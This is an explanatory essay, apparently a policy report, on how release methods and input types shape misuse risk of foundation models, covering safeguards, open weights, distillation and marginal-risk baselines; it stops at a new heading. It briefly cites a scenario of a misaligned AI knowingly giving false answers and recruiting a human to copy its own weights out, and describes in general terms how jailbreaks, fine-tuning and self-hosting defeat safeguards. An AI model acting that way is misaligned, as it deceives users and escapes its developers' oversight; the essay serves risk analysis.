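# How release method and type of input change the misuse risk of foundation models

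## Models, misuse and safeguards: the basic ideas

Foundation models are the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, image generators and many other products. How easily people can misuse a model to cause harm depends partly on how the developer released it and partly on the kinds of data the model takes in and produces.

A hosted chatbot runs on its provider's computers, and people send it messages over the internet. If the provider notices someone using it to draft fraudulent emails, the provider can block the replies and close the account. A downloaded image generator is a set of files on the user's own computer. There is no account to close, nobody else sees the requests, and the old files keep working even if the developer publishes a safer version. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a government-backed review of the evidence, reported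 that modified versions of downloadable image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

These two cases differ in who controls the running model and in its output, which is text in one case and images in the other. Either of these could explain a difference in harm, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish their effects.

### Models and how people reach them

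The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-3 could passably do many tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for, given only a request in ordinary language. This generality makes misuse hard to foresee, because a developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with the model.

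Some definitions are narrower. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, covers only models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model small enough to run on a home graphics card may fall below that size and still be used to cause harm, and the institute notes that many smaller, specialised models are open to harmful misuse. The Stanford definition is therefore more useful for any comparison that includes home image generators.

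A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The trained weights hold whatever the model has learned, including dangerous knowledge, and anyone who has the weight files can copy them. Running the model, called inference, means passing an input through the network to get an output, without changing the weights.

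Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on new data, usually to adapt it to a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for instance. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the effort of the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The same technique can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

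An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules that lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. With API access, a shop can build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model without receiving the weights. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the training happens on the provider's machines and the provider decides what to allow. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", although most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. There are several levels of access between a fully private model and one that anyone can download.

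A model is only part of the product that most people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software for processing content. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get the rest of the system, which includes many of the protections people associate with a chatbot.

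### Misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm, where "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its size. The institute doesn't give a formula for combining them. Multiplying them, the simplest method, would equate a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people with one near-certain death a year, though few people would plan for both in the same way. It makes sense to consider probability and size separately, and the institute asks developers to estimate likelihood and impact for each kind of misuse.

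Both numbers depend on the model, but also on the motives and resources of the people who might misuse it, the products companies build around it, and how well society can defend itself. The institute limits its draft to marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to existing dangers.

To make the estimates manageable, the institute asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile has four parts: the malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor would use the model, and how this would lead to harm. For example, a profile for a hosted chatbot might describe a small criminal group with poor English that wants to trick employees into giving up their passwords. The group uses the chatbot to write convincing emails tailored to each recipient. The harm occurs when an employee believes an email and types a password into a fake page, and the group uses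 the password to empty a company account.

The profile for the downloaded image generator is quite different. The task is to make a fake nude picture of a former partner, a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The actor is one person with a grudge and an ordinary computer, who supplies a photograph to a model that somebody else has already modified for the purpose. The mechanism has very few steps because the picture is itself the violation, and it does more damage as it spreads.

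Elsewhere in the draft, the institute words the profile slightly differently, asking developers to describe the whole chain of tasks that leads to harm and how much the model helps with each. This version suits the fraud better because it shows the steps where a chatbot helps little, such as moving the stolen money. A single capability can also appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a government would both like to automate the search for software vulnerabilities, but they would use the results differently.

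Misuse is one of several ways AI can do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies these largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. A mistake involves no bad intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. In what the paper calls misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended, for instance by giving a user confident answers that it has the information to recognise as false. The paper sets aside structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems with no single culprit.

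These categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help it copy its own weights out of the company. Fixing misalignment would not prevent misuse, because a model that does exactly what its user wants will also do what a fraudster wants. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other approaches could in principle avoid this trade-off.

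Google DeepMind's definition of misuse requires that the user act against the developer's intent. This fits a hosted chatbot well enough, but it fits the home image generator less well, because the last person to develop the model may have fine-tuned it specifically so that others could make sexual images of real people. NIST's definition requires only that someone deliberately causes harm, so it also covers this case.

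### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers and others can add safeguards in roughly five places, starting with the data and moving outwards.

The earliest safeguard is to leave material out of the training data that would teach a model something dangerous. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests biological sequence data and known CSAM or NCII images as candidates. Users cannot easily extract information that a model never learned. But the datasets are enormous, filters make errors, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. In their 2025 review, Bengio and colleagues considered filtering more promising for preventing help with weapons development than for preventing something as simple as offensive text.

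The next group of safeguards is trained into the model's weights, so a downloaded model has them too, at least at first. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Adversarial training extends this by training the model to resist attacks that developers invent, while "unlearning" methods try to suppress a dangerous ability the model has already acquired. These safeguards are brittle. A model will often comply with a request it was trained to refuse if the user rephrases it, which is known as a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo unlearning.

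A developer can also put separate programs around the model. A classifier may screen what the user sends, what the model produces, or both, and block anything that looks harmful. Other programs monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce a dangerous answer. These programs use extra computing power and work only if whoever runs the model switches them on. A chatbot provider has good reason to do so, but someone running the model on a home computer can leave them out.

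A provider can also use account controls to limit misuse. It can keep logs, restrict risky features to customers whose identity or purpose it has checked, and ban people who keep trying to get round the rules. But bans can also catch researchers who probe a model to make it safer, and a user can avoid detection by splitting a harmful task into questions that look innocent one at a time. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls controls of this kind "access safeguards", which keep bad actors out. It distinguishes them from "system safeguards", which stop someone who already has access from getting harmful results, and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two effective as attackers learn. Providers also need to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief with a copy is in much the same position as someone who downloaded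 an open model.

Finally, safeguards can sit outside the AI system. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, software firms can patch vulnerabilities, and banks can require a second proof of identity before they release money. These defences do not depend on which model the attacker used or how they got it, so they are especially relevant to open weights. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms that involve AI. Watermarks and other provenance marks are partly inside the system and partly outside it, since the generating software adds them but they are useful only if someone else later checks for them.

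None of these measures is reliable alone. Using developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, Bengio and colleagues estimate that attackers who got ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success, so a safeguard that blocks more than nine attempts in ten can still fail against a persistent attacker. Engineers therefore layer safeguards, a practice they call defence in depth. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand gets through all three.

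Combining safeguards can help in practice. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered a language model's training data and then added circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. The combination resisted attacks that put worked examples in the prompt, and performance on other tests was comparable. But the one-in-a-thousand calculation is optimistic, because safeguards tend to fail together. Wording that gets past refusal training may also get past a classifier, and a person who runs the weights on their own hardware removes the provider's classifiers and account checks at once.

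### Input and output

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. A multimodal model handles more than one kind. In policy discussions, people often use "input modality" for any data a model handles, whether as input or output, so "image models" may mean chatbots that read photographs, generators that produce pictures, or both. Reading images and generating them pose quite different misuse risks.

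Image input gives users another way to make a request. A person might photograph a page of text instead of typing it, or photograph a piece of equipment and ask what to do with it. If the model answers in text, any harm lies in that text, just as it would if the person had typed the question. But the type of input can affect whether safeguards recognise the request. A filter that reads only typed words will miss words in a photograph, which is why *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a paper on testing safeguards, recommends that filters also read text extracted from other kinds of input.

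Generating an image can itself cause harm, as with a sexual image of a real person. Written instructions for a weapon cause harm only after someone obtains the materials and follows the instructions, and each of those steps gives others a chance to intervene. Defences in the wider world can limit how far a harmful image spreads, but they act only after it exists, so prevention depends more on the training data, the weights and output checks.

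Many models do both. An image editor takes in a photograph of a real person and returns an altered one, so the input supplies the victim's likeness and the output causes the harm. The line between output that is harmful and output that helps someone do harm is also not perfectly sharp. Text such as a threatening letter can frighten its reader with no further work by the sender, while a cloned voice usually causes harm only once somebody answers the phone and believes it.

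## From vetted access to public download

A developer has many options between keeping an AI model to itself and publishing everything needed to rebuild it, although people often describe models as either open or closed. The choice affects what users can do with the model and how the developer can respond to misuse.

Discussions of release used to centre on which information to publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and, on the right computer, a tool they can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the weights. Shevlane called this structured access and described two kinds of control that it needs. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to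 get round the use controls.

Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute for vetted access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Shevlane observed that the model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it.

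A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options in six levels from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. One level was staged release, in which a developer widens access over time. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms. The table below leaves out staged release because it is a sequence of release methods, and divides some of Solaiman's other levels more finely.

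| Release method | What users can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Only the developer's staff can run the model | Full control, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted access | Approved people or organisations send requests, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public | Chooses the users, monitors them and can end their access |
| Public API | Anyone who can open an account sends requests or builds a product on the model | Screens and logs requests, closes accounts, changes or withdraws the model |
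| API with fine-tuning | Customers also train their own version on the provider's machines | As for a public API; can also refuse training data or delete a customised version |
| Hosting by third parties | Users send requests to a copy that another company runs | Contract or licence terms; the host handles daily checks |
| Gated download | Approved applicants run and modify the weights on their own machines | Chooses the first recipients, but cannot see what they do or prevent copying |
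| Open weights | Anyone can run, modify and pass on the model | Licence terms, and control of any service the developer runs itself |
| Full release with data and code | Anyone can also study the training data and repeat the training with changes | The same as for open weights |

Fine-tuning through an API lets customers change a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. Shevlane saw this as an advantage because the developer can allow some modifications and refuse others. However, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that fine-tuning can override the safeguards of closed models too, even when the customer means no harm.

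"Hosting by third parties" covers two different arrangements. A cloud company may serve a closed model under a contract that lets the developer set conditions or end the deal. A company that wants to serve an open-weight model needs no such contract, because it can download the files and decide which filters to run, if any. Solaiman and colleagues compared four leading language models in early 2025, two closed and two open-weight, and found that all four were available through third-party APIs. For Meta's Llama 3.1, they list no API from Meta itself.

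Gated download is the least stable release method in the table. The developer vets each applicant, but an approved researcher can share a password or send the files to a friend. Solaiman therefore considers gating an unreliable technical barrier, though it still makes sharing harder.

Once anyone can download a model, the licence is the only hold the developer still has over users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licences do much to prevent misuse, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in their terms. Licences also determine whether a release is open source in the strict sense. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, published the weights of its language model GLM-5.3 under a licence that requires some very large companies to get authorisation. According to noze's company blog post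 *GLM-5.3* (2026), that clause puts the licence outside the standard definition of open source, although smaller users will hardly notice it.

Full release adds one misuse risk, because someone with the data and training code can rerun the training and change what the model learns, for instance by putting back dangerous material that the developer had filtered out. This is unlikely for the largest models, because few people could pay for the training, but it is more realistic for small ones. The non-profit group EleutherAI published its early language models together with their training data, called the Pile, which is about 1,350 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

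### GLM-5.3: two weeks between service and download

Z.ai moved GLM-5.3 through several rows of the table in quick succession. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists subscriptions and an API while the weights were still "due", so paying customers could also use the model before the weights came out.

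*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a model of good practice. According to the framework, vetted partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, so this is partly the company's description of its own conduct. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

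It is hard to say how much the two weeks helped. Partners could look for flaws in important software before attackers had the same tool, but the software's owners then had to write fixes and persuade people to install them, which often takes longer than two weeks. Z.ai also used the time to strengthen its safeguards, but some of these were separate screening and monitoring programs that people who download the weights can leave out. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after publication.

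In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by tightly restricting access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Only trusted defenders could use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. The paper, written by Anthropic staff, also judges that GLM-5.3, from the competing developer Z.ai, came out without meaningful safeguards. Even if that judgement is too harsh, the timing shows a limit of vetted access, because Anthropic could decide who used its own model, but the defenders' advantage lasted only until another developer published something comparable.

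### Fable and Mythos: one model, two kinds of access

Anthropic offers its current top model under two release methods. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and cost the same. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks those safeguards, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme.

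The release method is therefore a property of the service, and two customers of the same model can present very different risks. Mythos and Fable also show why the order of the table is not a ranking by risk. Mythos is open to a more restricted set of users than Fable, but each of them can do more with it. If the verification programme approved one dishonest organisation, that customer might do more damage than many Fable users whose requests the safeguards block. Vetted access is safer only if the vetting is good enough to offset the added capability.

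Z.ai planned a similar "trusted access" programme for GLM-5.3, which would limit the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Such a programme can work much as Anthropic's does on Z.ai's own service, but applicants Z.ai rejects can still download the weights.

### When people use open weights through an API

That alternative is useful only to someone who can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible, which also depends on money, skill and a usable interface. An image generator that runs on a home computer is accessible to many people, and to more once somebody builds an app for it that needs no technical knowledge. A very large language model is accessible to fewer people.

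GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model needs about 20% more memory than the weights alone, so GLM-5.3 would need roughly 900 gigabytes, or seven of Nvidia's H200 chips. At the early 2025 price of about $32,000 each, the chips alone would cost around $224,000. The same money would buy about 50 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of output at Z.ai's launch price of $4.40 per million.

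Most people with modest needs will therefore find it easier to use a copy that someone else hosts. If they choose the developer's API, the developer can screen their requests and close their accounts, as it could with a closed model. For a small-time fraudster who wants a few hundred emails, those checks may be the only safeguards that matter in practice.

A more determined user can try a different host with weaker filters, rent suitable computers by the hour, or use a compressed version that needs less memory. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), where people download the weights, links to 37 such versions. NIST (2026) assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026 and found it possibly more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But NIST added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist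 jailbreaks. Testing the developer's API is therefore much more useful for judging casual misuse of an open-weight model than for judging what a capable group could do with it.

### Theft and distillation

A closed model's abilities can also spread without its developer releasing it, if someone steals the weights or trains another model to imitate its outputs.

An outsider might break into a server and copy the weights, or an employee might steal them, so Shevlane counts strong cybersecurity among the modification and reproduction controls. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The company had planned to publish them anyway, so it mostly lost time that it could have spent on precautions.

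Theft would be a greater loss if the developer never intended to publish the model. A government that stole the model might keep its copy secret and use it for espionage, while a thief who posted the files online would turn a closed model into an open-weight one. In either case, anyone who wanted to run the model would still need the hardware to do so.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes many prompts, sends them to the stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Many companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller ones, the smallest of which can run on a personal computer.

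Anyone with an account can distil a closed model too. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, plus a charge for the prompts, which is far less than the cost of training a leading model from scratch. The answers don't contain the weights, so the buyer still needs a reasonably good model to train on them. The copy may perform worse than the original, especially on tasks the prompts didn't cover. It also may not have the original's refusals, since the buyer chooses which answers to include. Developers can limit how many requests an account makes and look for suspicious patterns, but a request sent to train a rival model may look like any other. Selling access to a closed model can therefore help competitors catch up even if the weights stay private.

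### Why publication is hard to reverse

A developer that keeps a model behind an API can still publish the weights later, but it cannot get them back once they are published. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", and Tse and colleagues, who are much more favourable to open release, also describe it as one-way.

Nobody can predict all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released. Someone may discover a new way to misuse it, or combine it with a tool that did not exist at the time. A developer that waits can still choose between keeping access restricted and allowing public download, which is a good argument for staged release when the risks are uncertain. But waiting has drawbacks. Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software also need strong defensive tools, and a delay leaves them dependent on whichever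 companies decide who qualifies for access.

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can still reduce their reach by deleting its own download page and asking other sites to do the same, which would at least deter people who aren't looking very hard. By then, there may be many copies. The model card for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in one month. Some of those were probably repeat downloads, but a single surviving copy is enough for someone to post the model again. If Z.ai found a serious flaw in GLM-5.3, it could correct the version on its own API within hours. Other hosts could choose whether to install the correction, and people running the model on their own machines might never hear of it.

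## Marginal risk: compared with what?

A developer cannot take back published weights, so it needs to judge beforehand how much harm the release would add. Many misuses of a model are also possible without it. A fraudster can copy an old email, and someone who wants a fake nude picture can make one in Photoshop. The marginal risk of a release is the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. Calculating that difference requires a baseline, a description of what attackers could do without the release. Different baselines can lead to very different estimates for the same model.

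*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. The method adapts threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

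### The six steps

The method deals with one kind of misuse at a time. The authors' own analysis of NCII shows what each step involves.

1. Identify the threat, including who is likely to attempt the misuse, much as in a threat profile. For NCII the attackers are typically individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk, leaving open models out. People had long made such pictures in Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with simpler machine-learning techniques.
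3. Describe the existing defences, again leaving open models out. A non-profit called Stop NCII, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across online platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. People can fine-tune an open image model to produce pictures of one particular person. Once somebody shares the fine-tuned version, it is much easier for a beginner to use than Photoshop.
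5. Judge how easily society can defend against the new risk. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so the authors thought it infeasible to stop their spread. They did think websites could crack down on models tailored to make NCII.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Here the authors assumed that people would go on misusing the models already in circulation, even if later ones had strong safeguards.

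They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of NCII.

By contrast, the paper judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail. When given the same piece of faulty code, ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open-weight model, both found the fault. A closed provider could watch for such requests but would struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own work. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems.

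That judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. This assumption looks much weaker now that Z.ai has delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. The method still works, but anyone using it today has to gather new evidence at each step.

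### Seven studies, scored in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, by checking how fully they covered the six steps. Six of the seven were incomplete. The table gives one important gap in each.

| Kind of misuse | An important gap in the study |
|---|---|
| Targeted fraudulent emails | Did not examine whether AI-written emails get past existing filters |
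| Malicious software | Did not compare open models with closed ones or with information online |
| Disinformation | Estimated the savings on writing the material, but not the cost of distributing it |
| Biological weapons | Did not compare the model's help with information online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Made little direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| NCII | Did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop |
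| CSAM | None; the study covered all six steps |

In the complete study, Thiel and colleagues (2023) reported a baseline, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion and models based on it. They also described harms that a count of images would miss. For instance, offenders can generate new images of children who have already been abused, and investigators must spend time separating real victims from artificial ones.

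The scores are an early 2024 judgement of the evidence in studies published between 2019 and 2023, not of the danger itself. An incomplete study could still be right about the risk, but it could not show, without further evidence, that open models had increased it.

Biology shows why the comparison matters. A summary from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, contrasts an MIT study that had no internet-only baseline with later experiments by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND that did. In those experiments, people with a language model were not significantly better at finding information for making biological weapons than people with only the internet. But the results apply to the models of the time. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

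### A worked example

A simple formula makes it easier to see what a baseline does:

Expected harm = number of would-be attackers × chance that each succeeds × average harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version that also counts how often each attacker tries. It breaks the chance of success into the chance of completing each stage of an attack. For example, if an attack has three stages, which succeed 50%, 20% and 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01). A model that doubles the chance of success at any one stage doubles the chance for the whole attack, even if it doesn't help with the other two.

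There is little data on harm that people have caused with AI, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range for each number. They estimate the risk without AI first, then how much AI adds, and combine the ranges by running many random simulations. The example below uses single, invented numbers instead of ranges and assumes that 1,000 people each attempt a certain kind of fraud once.

| What the attackers can use | Chance each succeeds | Expected incidents | Incidents the open release adds to this |
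|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| The new model through a safeguarded API | 1.2% | 12 | 8 |
| A rival's open model | 1.9% | 19 | 1 |
| The new model as an open release | 2% | 20 | – |

If each incident costs the victim $50,000, the same open release adds $500,000 of harm compared with existing tools, $400,000 compared with the API and $50,000 compared with the rival's model.

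A release can also change the number of attackers. If the open release were so easy to use that another 500 people tried the fraud, there would be 30 incidents, 20 more than with existing tools. This matters especially for image generators, because an app that needs no skill can attract people who would never have learned to use Photoshop.

The API figure depends on how well the safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can jailbreak a hosted model or remove some of its protections by fine-tuning. If attackers found a reliable jailbreak that raised their success rate through the API to 1.8%, the open release would add only 2 incidents.

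### Choosing the baseline

Each comparison in the table suits a different decision. A government that wants to know whether AI has made fraud worse should compare the model with existing tools. A developer choosing between an API and a public download should compare the download with the API. The developer can also compare its model with the rival's to see how much difference its own restraint would make if the rival changed nothing.

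Official documents mostly use a baseline that includes other AI models. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the amount by which a release increases risk beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft similarly tells developers to account for the models and other digital tools that attackers already have. Under either definition, the marginal risk in the example would be 1 incident. The institute also asks developers to consider whether a model would make attacks cheaper, more frequent or more effective, how many malicious people there might be, and what physical obstacles they would still face.

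*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the company's open-weight gpt-oss models with closed models and with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before testing it, but did not do the same to the other open-weight models. An attacker could fine-tune those as well, so the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss would add.

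The figure of 1 incident also depends on attackers using the rival's model if the new one isn't released. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. If half the attackers in the example had never heard of the rival's model and would otherwise use existing tools, there would be 14.5 expected incidents without the new release. The release would then add 5.5 if everyone used it.

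Another problem arises even if attackers know about every model. There are 19 incidents with only the rival's model available, 20 with only the new one, and 20 with both if everyone uses the better one. Withdrawing the new model would therefore prevent 1 incident and withdrawing the rival's would prevent none, but withdrawing both would prevent 10. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, although the two models together have doubled the number of incidents from 10 to 20.

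Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at mines run by five different companies, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

### The rising baseline

If the baseline includes existing models, it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 10% to the risk that existed just before its release. Each developer might reasonably call its own increase acceptable, but the increases compound, and after the fifth release the risk is 61% higher than at the start.

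*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging each open-weight release by comparison with the last could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It considers this bad policy because developers cannot withdraw open weights. OpenAI drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Because it would have few useful ways to intervene after releasing gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model added to existing technology.

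A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that a developer can also get around a limit on marginal risk by splitting an increase across several releases. If the limit is 10% per release, two releases that add 6% each would pass, while a single release that adds 12% would fail. Total risk also depends on the number of developers, so if ten companies each add 1% a month, it would rise by about 10% a month and more than triple in a year.

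Some company policies allow this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let it lower its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. These are serious conditions, but if every other company promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that company would largely determine the standard.

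European transport regulators also use a comparison, under the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. This works well when new trains replace old ones, because the standard improves as the old trains are retired. But a new open-weight model doesn't remove its predecessors, so attackers can choose whichever suits them best.

There are still good reasons to compare a model with its competitors. In the worked example, a developer that refuses to publish prevents one incident but denies the model to everyone with a legitimate use for it. Risk also doesn't have to grow with each release, since defenders can patch software or improve their filters in between.

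One alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, objected in a 2025 report that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. It also noted that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Its members had not settled on one approach. Anthropic, for example, used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk, but reserved the right to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor crossed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections.

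Reporting two numbers would solve part of the problem. In the example, a developer would report that its release adds 1 incident to what the rival's model already makes possible, and that the total is 10 higher than it would be with only the tools that existed before either model. The first number helps with the decision about this release, and governments and the industry can use the second to see when the total has grown too large. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. It recommends that they state the baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. A single company cannot do much about the total, so reducing it would probably require agreements between developers or action by governments.

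### Missing evidence

Some readers took "marginal risk" to mean a small risk. Kapoor et al., who proposed the framework in 2024, replied that they meant risk compared with closed models and other technology, and agreed that developers should assess it in advance. Their finding on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) shows that a marginal risk can be large.

The objection that weak evidence may only reflect weak monitoring is harder to answer. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open-weight models cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace particular cases. In the invented example, suppose that all 20 frauds involve the open release and investigators have a 5% chance of identifying the model in each case. They would still have a 36% chance of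 linking none of the frauds to it.

The framework deals only partly with poor monitoring. An analyst should record it under "uncertainty and assumptions" and should not treat missing evidence of misuse as evidence of safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models came out. A provider with API logs can do some of this, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on police reports, security firms and academic research.

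These outside sources document misuse much better for some kinds of output than for others. A Stanford HAI policy brief noted that the harms of open models were better documented for CSAM and NCII than for other kinds of misuse. An abusive image can turn up on a forum, where researchers can count it and sometimes identify the model that made it. If someone uses a language model to plan a break-in or find a software flaw, the victim sees only the attack. Text models may therefore look safer than image models partly because their misuse leaves fewer traces.

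## API access: what the provider can control

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, which gives the provider many chances to stop misuse. If a small criminal group asks a chatbot to write password-stealing emails, the request has to get past several controls before the group receives an answer, and other controls can catch the group later.

### Before the model answers

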